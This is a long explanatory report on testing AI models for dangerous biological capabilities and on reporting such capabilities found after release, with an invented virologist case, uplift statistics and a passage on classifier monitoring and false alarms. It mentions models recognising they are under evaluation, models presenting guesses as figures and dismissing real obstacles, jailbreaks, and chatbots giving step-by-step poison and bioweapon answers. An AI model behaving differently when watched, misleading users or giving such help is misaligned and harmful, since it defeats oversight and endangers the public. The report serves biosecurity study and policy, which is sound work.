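# Reporting dangerous biological capabilities discovered in AI models after release

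## How biological risks are tested before a model is released

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can help with much of the reading, planning, data analysis and troubleshooting in biological research. Some of that help would be just as useful to someone building a weapon. A model has a dangerous biological capability when it can materially help someone make, enhance, obtain or release a pathogen or toxin that could cause mass harm. The leading developers look for such capabilities before releasing a model and publish a report on their findings. Users may still discover later that the model can do more than the developer believed.

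This report uses one invented example throughout. Three months after a model's release, a virologist unconnected to the developer finds that the model reliably gives expert-level help. The developer had said in its published safety report that the model could not give this help. Nobody has been harmed. How surprising the finding is depends on what the developer tested and what it concluded.

### Models and terms

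General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, learn from enormous collections of text. Their developers do not usually specialise them for biology. But the models learn about virology and genetic engineering from the scientific papers, books and online discussions in that text, as Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and they predict or design biological molecules. One of them, Evo 2, learned from about nine trillion DNA base pairs, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

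Many design tools are free to download. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools that the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Some language models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their numerical parameters, then run and alter them without the developer's involvement. The large language-model companies, which mostly keep their weights private, carry out the pre-release assessment described below.

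Testers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources open to them, usually the internet. Much of biology is dual use, so knowledge that helps an attacker can also help someone develop a vaccine. Developers therefore tend to leave the knowledge in the model and put safeguards around it. They train the model to refuse some requests, limit who may use it, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan prompts and answers and flag or block dangerous ones. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give answers its safeguards should prevent.

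Anthropic's newest models show how a model's capabilities can differ from what its users can access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers block most biology research tasks, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Under an arrangement called trusted access, vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

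### From threshold to published report

An assessment starts from a threshold that the developer sets in its safety framework, the document that specifies which protections each level of capability requires. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology as covering a model that could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, known kinds of weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

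Neither company defines these levels by a score, so someone has to judge whether the evidence shows "meaningful" or "significant" help. The developer can also change the threshold. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

The cheapest way to test a model for biological risk is with a question benchmark. A prominent one is the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, an organisation that builds and runs biosecurity tests for AI models. Its 322 questions cover practical virology, especially troubleshooting experiments, which people normally learn in the lab. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities got 22.1% right, and the leading model in the original study got 43.8%. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, above every human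 expert who had taken the test. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a score of 58%, but on an updated implementation of the test, so this score is not strictly comparable with GPT-5.5's.

Scores like these no longer distinguish frontier models from one another, and developers have moved to longer tasks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two virology tasks in which a model has to design a complex process from beginning to end. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that gene-synthesis companies' screening would miss. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets, but Anthropic puts little weight on the result because the automatic grading may pass designs that don't work biologically and reject valid ones. The company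 intends to retire the test.

For the higher threshold, Anthropic used unpublished problems from the company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of further sequences and then proposes better ones. Dyno had already given the problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and Mythos 5.1 matched the best performers. Anthropic treats this skill as an early indicator because a model would need it to design novel weapons, though it would not be enough on its own.

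The next step is expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped. They usually work with a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Anthropic rates uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. That is a wide spread for a small panel, and the company's decision relies heavily on such ratings.

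The reviewers' comments are more informative than the numbers. The model was strong at planning and reviewing literature, but it also made order-of-magnitude scaling errors, presented guesses as figures, and assured users that real obstacles were no problem until challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught the mistakes, while others built on them. On this evidence, the model is more useful to an expert than to a novice, which matters for the invented case because the person who finds the capability is an expert.

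Studies with human participants come closest to measuring uplift. In trials that Anthropic reported in 2025, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

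There is less evidence from laboratories. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic saw no uplift, although even those with only the internet did surprisingly well at the basic procedures. Chan and colleagues review a randomised trial with 153 participants in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though it brought modest gains in intermediate steps. They also cite a 2026 study of digital tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The laboratory trial is the best reason to think that the need for hands-on skill still protects against misuse, but it tested novices using models that are now well over a year old.

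Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, pointed out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that nobody can test a person actually building a bioweapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio added that a jump in ability is easy to detect in cybersecurity, but detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments.

The release decision then depends on both the model's capability and its safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk of high-risk launches and advises the company's leadership, and a board committee provides oversight. They can delay a release, limit who may use the model or turn off features. Anthropic found it hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, so it treated the model as if it did and applied the matching protections: classifiers,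 access controls, bounties for reporting weaknesses, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. With these in place, it judged the catastrophic risk low but "still not negligible". It decided that the model does not reach CB-2 but restricted dual-use biology research anyway.

Anthropic explains its reasoning in a system card published with each model and in a periodic risk report, which covers all its models and describes the protections in depth. The system card is more useful to anyone who later finds something unexpected, because it gives specific grounds for the decision. Mythos 5.1 stayed below CB-2 because testers found its ideas unoriginal, its strategic judgement poor, its summaries of the literature sometimes wrong and its technical estimates badly calibrated. If an outside specialist reliably got original and well-calibrated work from the model, those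 results would contradict the grounds for the decision.

### What the tests can miss

Outside testers may have only days with a model before its release. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Three of its scientists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models. They did not systematically test the safeguards against jailbreaks. After a release, far more people, with a much wider range of specialities, have months to try to jailbreak the model. Developers also limit their own testing. For models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic may leave out the most laborious studies, such as uplift trials, because it considers them unlikely to change the assessment.

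Test results also depend on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities, which the field calls elicitation. When Anthropic asked its own science fellows to red-team Mythos 5.1, they found that they needed their subject expertise to frame questions that produced anything useful. The company concedes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is still "a challenging and error-prone process", even for researchers with long experience of language models. Mythos 5.1 also improved on every measure of the RNA problem when it had 24 hours of computing time instead of the usual two, a larger allowance of text and earlier attempts to learn from. A low score may therefore reflect the set-up of the test as much as the limits of the model.

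Refusals hide a model's ability more directly. On a SecureBio test about human pathogens of particular concern, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. A tester who counted refusals as wrong answers would conclude that Claude knew almost nothing about these pathogens. In the conversations with GPT-5.5, two of SecureBio's three experts could not establish how much the models knew about the experts' own branches of virology, which they were best placed to judge, because the models declined so often. On several tasks, GPT-5.5 refused but then gave part of the answer.

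Helpful-only versions exist to get round this problem, but the one Anthropic used to red-team Mythos 5.1 still refused occasionally. Anthropic also suspects that the weaknesses testers recorded were somewhat worse in that version than in the released model. It says that this modestly lowers its confidence. A newer difficulty is that models can recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were under evaluation than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

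Other changes come after release, when people connect a model to new tools and to "scaffolding", software that lets it plan, call other programs and act on the results. Chan and colleagues describe how scaffolding can make a system more capable than the model alone, and can even enable help that the model alone would withhold. Junior researchers using one such system, CRISPR-GPT, carried out successful gene-editing experiments. SecureBio noticed that, in its agent tests, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with tools, such as wrong indentation in a script. Better scaffolding could plausibly remove such errors without any change to the model. But Anthropic found that better prompting and software only somewhat reduced Mythos 5.1's failures, and that the gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted.

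Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, can change the model itself. As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned the model on data from such viruses and gave it a modest version of an ability the developers had meant to withhold. The developer of an open-weight model cannot prevent or detect this kind of change, so a pre-release test covers only the original version of a model that other people will continue to alter.

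Anthropic adds that its automated tests are bounded tasks, so they may not detect a broad improvement that makes biological research more productive. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues (2024) said developers should set up mechanisms for reporting any "unanticipated post-deployment demonstration of dangerous biological capabilities."

### Where models stood in late 2026

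The broadest public measure is SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several biosecurity benchmarks into one score. SecureBio launched it in June 2026 with a public dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years of models. By then the leading models had passed the human-expert baselines, and scores were still rising. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky tasks. A lower score can therefore reflect tighter safeguards even when the model is more capable. Because the index is built from benchmarks, it does not show how much of this ability would carry over to a laboratory.

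Anthropic's assurances have weakened in two steps. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons. It was still confident about more skilled users, writing later that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research. In September 2026 it withdrew that assurance too, writing in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the evidence on current models is no longer certain and "we cannot make that same assurance". The company gives this as its reason for restricting a wide range of dual-use biology on its recent models.

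The 2026 system cards show that the remaining margin below CB-2 is narrow. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 brought modest gains in September. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2.

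Part of the evidence for that last decision was an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a problem with the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

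Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have led it to conclude otherwise. He expects that some model will eventually make a step change, or that someone will find a way around the weaknesses that now limit these models. He is not convinced that this method of testing will catch either development in advance.

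## What counts as an unanticipated dangerous capability

Under a working definition, a discovery counts as an unanticipated dangerous capability if it meets four conditions. The ability must be dangerous. It must contradict or exceed the assessment on which the developer based the release. People outside the company must already have access to the model. Whoever reports the ability must have evidence for it, not just a suspicion. The laws that require reports use different definitions.

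### Applying the definition

Because so much of biology is dual use, the word "dangerous" needs some content. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* includes a list of biological abilities that developers could report. In general terms, it covers a model that can:

- provide dual-use biological information;
- identify which biological agents are most hazardous and easiest to obtain;
- explain how to acquire or make a controlled agent, or a pathogen that could cause a pandemic;
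- carry out the whole synthesis of a controlled agent;
- design a working alternative to a controlled agent, or enhance one in ways that biosecurity experts already treat as a concern;
- combine existing ideas into new biological tools;
- help to turn biology into a weapon;
- spot weaknesses in defences against biological threats.

These abilities vary widely in seriousness. Almost any general model can provide some dual-use information, as can a university library, and reporting every instance would make the important cases hard to find. Kolt and colleagues also asked for evidence of marginal improvements over methods that do not use AI, which makes the list usable. A model's help is dangerous when it brings someone materially closer to causing mass harm than they could have come without it.

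Whether an ability is unanticipated depends on the developer's safety report. A finding contradicts the developer's assessment if the developer wrote that the model lacked the ability, and exceeds it if the developer never tested for the ability or tested for it and found much less. Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to help people with a basic technical background make progress towards known weapons, so an outsider who demonstrates this has only confirmed that working assumption. If a developer published no assessment, any dangerous ability is unanticipated as far as the public is concerned.

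Hedged wording makes this condition harder to apply. When Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, its higher threshold, it added that substituting for world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". Someone who found one of those areas would have discovered something the company half expected. The finding would still be worth reporting, because the company did not know which areas they were.

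Availability matters because it limits what the developer can do. Before release, a company can hold the model back, but afterwards users may already be benefiting from the capability without anyone having noticed. A model counts as available if vetted organisations can use it under trusted access or if anyone can download it, in which case the developer cannot take it back.

Evidence means material that another specialist could examine and dispute, such as saved answers from a known version of the model. A general belief that a newer model must be more capable is a reason to test it, but is not enough to justify a report.

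### The virologist's finding

The following invented case meets all four conditions. A university virologist uses a widely available model to work out why her experiments with a harmless virus keep failing. The developer had written in its safety report that the model's advice on such problems was fluent but unreliable, and that users would need a specialist to correct it. Three months after the release, the virologist notices that she no longer needs to correct the model's advice.

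To check, she goes through her old laboratory notebooks and picks 30 failed experiments whose causes she later established but never published. She describes each one to the model in a fresh conversation, and it identifies the right cause and suggests a workable remedy for 26 of them. Two colleagues grade the answers independently and agree with her. The skill would be just as useful to someone working with a dangerous virus.

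She used no jailbreak. The developer's classifiers let her questions through because the company had not believed the model had expert-level ability in this area that needed safeguards. As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused the model in this way or been harmed.

### Capability, safeguard, misuse and harm

People often describe four different events as "an AI biosecurity incident". Each can happen without the other three.

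| Event | An example in which it happens alone |
|---|---|
| New capability | The virologist finds that the model is better at troubleshooting than its developer believed. |
| Failed safeguard | A tester uses a jailbreak to get help that the developer already knew the model could give, then deletes the answer. |
| Misuse | A user asks a model to help plan an attack. The model refuses, and the user gives up. |
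| Harm | A student follows a model's confident but wrong advice in a permitted experiment and catches an infection. |

After a jailbreak, the developer has to repair the safeguard that failed, but its assessment of what the model can do may be entirely correct. A capability finding means that assessment was wrong, so the safeguards may be in the wrong places even if they all work as intended.

A single study can produce evidence about both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examined how much language models help novices with computer-based biology tasks. The improvement in the novices' answers is evidence about capability. The study also found that 89.6% of those with model access gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This is evidence about safeguards, although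 some participants may have met refusals without mentioning them.

### Ranking the evidence

A single alarming answer is the weakest evidence of a dangerous capability. It shows only that the model produced the text once, and the biology may be wrong however frightening it sounds. One specialist who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in early 2026 noted that some of the model's technical solutions would have guaranteed failure.

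Grading by experts is better, as long as they stay within their own field. Several of Anthropic's testers concluded that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that they might have missed its errors on unfamiliar subjects. Under the company's rules for reading uplift ratings, a single grader's high rating would not change its assessment. It treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model has reached CB-1, the lower threshold. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, must give the top rating of 4.

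A benchmark score ranks higher because every model gets the same questions and the answers are fixed in advance. An outsider can also compare the score with the developer's. But the score doesn't account for the person using the model. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use that skill to do laboratory work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter, while a novice may not know which details to include.

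A controlled human study addresses this by giving the model to some people and withholding it from others. The strongest evidence is a laboratory result showing that the model's help works on living material as well as in theory. Nobody should make a dangerous pathogen to test a model, so researchers use harmless stand-ins, and there is always some doubt about how well the results apply to dangerous pathogens.

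This order is only a guide, since a careful panel of specialists can provide better evidence than a badly run trial. The person making the report also doesn't have to produce every kind of evidence on the list. The virologist's evidence falls somewhere between expert grading and a small private benchmark. With 30 cases, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. Even a rate of 70% would be hard to reconcile with "unreliable", so she has enough to report without running her own trial.

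### Calculating uplift

Uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. Suppose a university group follows up the virologist's finding with a small trial in which 80 biology students attempt a harmless laboratory task. Forty have the model and the internet, and the other 40 have only the internet. If 18 students succeed with the model (45%) and 10 succeed without it (25%), the measured uplift is 20 percentage points.

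Another 80 students would produce a somewhat different number. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For success rates p₁ and p₂ in two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 40] ≈ 0.104

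The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 20 points, to each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0 to 40 points.

A reporter should conclude that the model probably helps, but that the trial was too small to rule out either no effect or a very large one. Saying that the model nearly doubles the success rate would overstate the result, but saying that the trial found no significant uplift would be just as misleading, because many readers would take it to mean that the model is safe. The report should give the estimate, the interval, the task and the kind of people who attempted it. A larger trial, with 160 people in each group and the same success rates, would narrow the interval to about 10 to 30 points.

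Results also look different depending on how researchers express them. In the invented trial, the students with the model succeeded 1.8 times as often as those without it, but the odds ratio, which compares successes divided by failures (18/22 against 10/30), is 2.45. The earlier figure of 4.16 for digital tasks, from the study by Zhang and colleagues, is also an odds ratio. In that study, the novices' accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large relative gain, but most of their answers were still wrong.

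The phrase "without the model" also leaves open what the model should be compared with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, compared a model with ordinary internet search. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared the developer's model with a rival's. That comparison can show whether one more release adds to the danger. But if each developer compares its new model only with the last one, each increase in danger can look small even when the total increase is large.

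### What the trials of 2025 and 2026 found

The clearest gains for novices have come on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people difficult questions and programming problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with model access averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them. However, only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so the virology scores depend on how a very small group worked.

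Results have been weaker for planning an attack, which is a broader task. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used internet search, another used a pre-release frontier model, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. For both new and revised plans, the researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale.

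No measure in biology met that standard, although the experts rated 19% of the model-assisted biological plans as equivalent to expert instruction. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have inferred an uplift that the comparison did not show. The standard is demanding, though. A model that greatly helped people start a plan but did little to improve a finished one would not meet it.

Reflection published a much smaller planning trial in November 2026. Ten novices used its Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to plan on paper how to reconstruct a virus. The company concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. But the trial had no control group using only the internet, so it could compare the two models but not measure the uplift from either.

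People with more training appear to get further. For its April 2026 system card, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work. The 12 biologists with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the ten with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six biologists with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt contained two critical failures.

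Two months later, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled in using language models and asked each pair to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outscored all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the pairs with specialists scored slightly higher, but it reported that graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Neither exercise had a group without the model, so neither measured uplift. The results suggest, though, that a trained biologist with a current model can perform nearly as well as a specialist in a neighbouring field.

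Laboratory trials are rarer, and their results conflict. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents the results of two years of testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI models were almost five times more likely than those with only the internet to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus, a capability that AISI tested in a real laboratory. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. AISI also found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments, the skill in the virologist's case.

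The largest public laboratory trial, the one with 153 novices mentioned earlier, had less dramatic results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed the participants through eight weeks of four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half had only the internet. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. These were at first the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families and models such as o3, and later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The tasks modelled the stages of making a virus, using a harmless one, and participants had to work out the methods for themselves.

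Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). By the definition above, that is an uplift of minus 1.4 percentage points. But so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

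The partial results look better for the models, with people who had them ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, describes this as a positive trend that falls short of significance. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have a very large average effect, but it does little to rule out a modest one.

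It is less clear why the models helped so little. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practised skill that people acquire by watching and doing. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Another is that the models were often wrong. Participants received incorrect DNA sequences and unsuitable materials, particularly in the cloning task. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, SecureBio and RAND later analysed the transcripts and found frequent incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. The difference matters for any forecast because a better model can give fewer wrong answers but cannot do much about a user's lack of practical skill.

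Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies and recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. They also expect uplift to vary with expertise. People with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The two largest trials included some biology students, but Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a biology degree, and Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Neither trial shows what a trained biologist could gain. A report of a new capability should therefore specify the kind of user the capability would help. The virologist's evidence so far concerns only users who can describe a failed experiment as well as she can.

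### The objection that the information is already public

Developers sometimes respond to a finding by saying that the information is publicly available. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave this response in April 2026 after biosecurity experts described disturbing conversations with chatbots. The argument can matter legally because California's SB 53 excludes some publicly accessible information from the risks it covers.

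A determined reader could find the same papers the models learned from, and information is only part of the problem. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of completing them all is below 1%. If a model raised the odds on three of those steps to 80%, the overall chance would roughly quadruple, but only to about 3%.

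However, that calculation assumes a single attempt at each step. Someone who can work out what went wrong may try again, so the reply to the objection focuses on skills that a collection of facts does not provide. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out that knowing why a delicate virology experiment has failed, and how to fix the next one, is an essential skill that a textbook alone cannot teach. Selecting the right information also matters. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio contrasts typing one question and receiving a synthesised answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

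The trials offer some support for this reply. The control groups in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues had the public internet, so any advantage from having a model came on top of what was already public. The advantage disappeared on a long virology problem for which Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, which was already public, at the start. The average score was 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the hard part, which was finding the right source, although an omission in the participants' instructions and some model refusals also affected that test. Elsewhere in the study, correcting major errors seemed to explain more of the improvement than explanations or information gathering did.

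It is therefore best to check the objection. A reporter can ask whether someone with a search engine, the same training and the same amount of time would have obtained equivalent help. If so, the finding is probably not dangerous in the relevant sense, however alarming the text looks. It is fairly clear that the virologist would not have obtained equivalent help this way. The general principles behind the model's diagnoses are in the literature, but she had never published the causes of her 30 failed experiments, so no search could have returned them.

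## How developers learn of it from their own users

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, so its records may hold the first evidence of a dangerous capability. But companies built their monitoring to catch misuse, and someone can reveal a new capability without misusing the model. For example, a virologist's questions about a harmless virus might reveal one without triggering a classifier. Open-weight models leave no central record, because people run them on their own machines.

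### From a flag to a finding

An investigation often begins with a classifier. Some classifiers work in real time, as Anthropic describes in its February 2026 risk report. Others can review stored conversations later, when speed and computing power matter less, and may catch more. Users can also report a dangerous answer from within the product or by email. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists further sources, including the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information.

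A flag means only that a conversation resembles what the classifier's builders were worried about. A reviewer has to find out what the user was doing, and an automated summary can make that faster. Anthropic produced a summary for each of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Summaries are riskier in biology because they may omit the one technical detail that makes an answer dangerous, so reviewers need access to the original conversation.

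A human reviewer then decides whether the flag was a mistake. OpenAI uses AI systems and human reviewers to enforce its rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, and can suspend accounts or involve the police. If the conversation still looks worrying, investigators search for linked accounts, because one conversation rarely shows a whole project. In one case described below, Anthropic traced an account's logins to proxy servers that a group of banned accounts had also used.

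Up to this point, the investigators want to know who the user is and what they are trying to do. To make a capability finding, they also need a specialist to establish whether the model's help was correct and whether it was better than the developer had believed. Suppose a user asks the invented model why an experiment with a dangerous virus keeps failing, and a classifier flags the answer. If the diagnosis is right and the developer had called such advice unreliable in its safety report, it has a possible capability finding. It should then test the same version of the model on similar problems and count the successes.

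Investigators can easily skip comparing a case with the model's system card. Anthropic's threat investigators work in five steps, which the company calls detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt and strengthen. The steps lead to a banned account and better safeguards, but not necessarily back to the system card. An investigator could close a case successfully without telling the people who assessed the model that it had done better than they expected.

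### Why nearly all flags are false alarms

Truly dangerous conversations are so rare that even a very accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. In an invented example, people have 100 million conversations with a model, and 10 of these are dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- dangerous conversations flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
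- harmless conversations flagged: 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

The chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous is therefore 9.5 / 100,009.5, or about 1 in 10,500. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 8,300 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. After thousands of false alarms, a tired reviewer could easily dismiss a real case.

Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. A classifier that caught all 10 dangerous conversations would add only half a case to those flagged, whereas one with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 90,000 fewer flags. Developers can get a similar effect by adding a second stage. If an automated summary step passed on 90% of the dangerous conversations it received and only 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would see about 1,000 harmless conversations and 8.55 dangerous ones, and could finish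 in about 84 hours. The system would, however, miss 1.45 of the 10 dangerous conversations instead of 0.5. The calculation assumes that the two stages make different mistakes, but both may wrongly flag a vaccine researcher's questions.

Grouping flags by account also helps. If the 100 million conversations came from 10 million people with 10 conversations each, and false alarms fell at random, only about one innocent person would collect three or more flags. Someone whose 10 conversations were all dangerous would almost certainly collect at least eight. In practice, false alarms are not random, because people who work on viruses every day will set off the classifier repeatedly. A list of the most-flagged accounts would therefore contain many legitimate virologists.

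In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring (searching stored conversations afterward) because the results were not actionable enough to prioritize it. Base rates are a plausible explanation, although the company did not mention them.

The 95% in the example also applies only to dangers that the classifier's builders had in mind. The detection rate for a capability that nobody anticipated could be close to zero.

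### The ChatGPT queries

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal published an investigation into biological queries that OpenAI had found on ChatGPT. Beginning in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked the chatbot how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries were about poisons. The company's safeguards blocked the majority, as Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports, but some users received step-by-step answers. Experts in biology and terrorism who later reviewed the conversations judged some answers lethally accurate and simple enough for someone with high-school biology to follow, according to Herald Corp's *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*.

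OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, the company said that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could harm people, and that it reports conversations to law enforcement when it identifies an imminent and credible risk. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger". The investigation found that people had put similar requests to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

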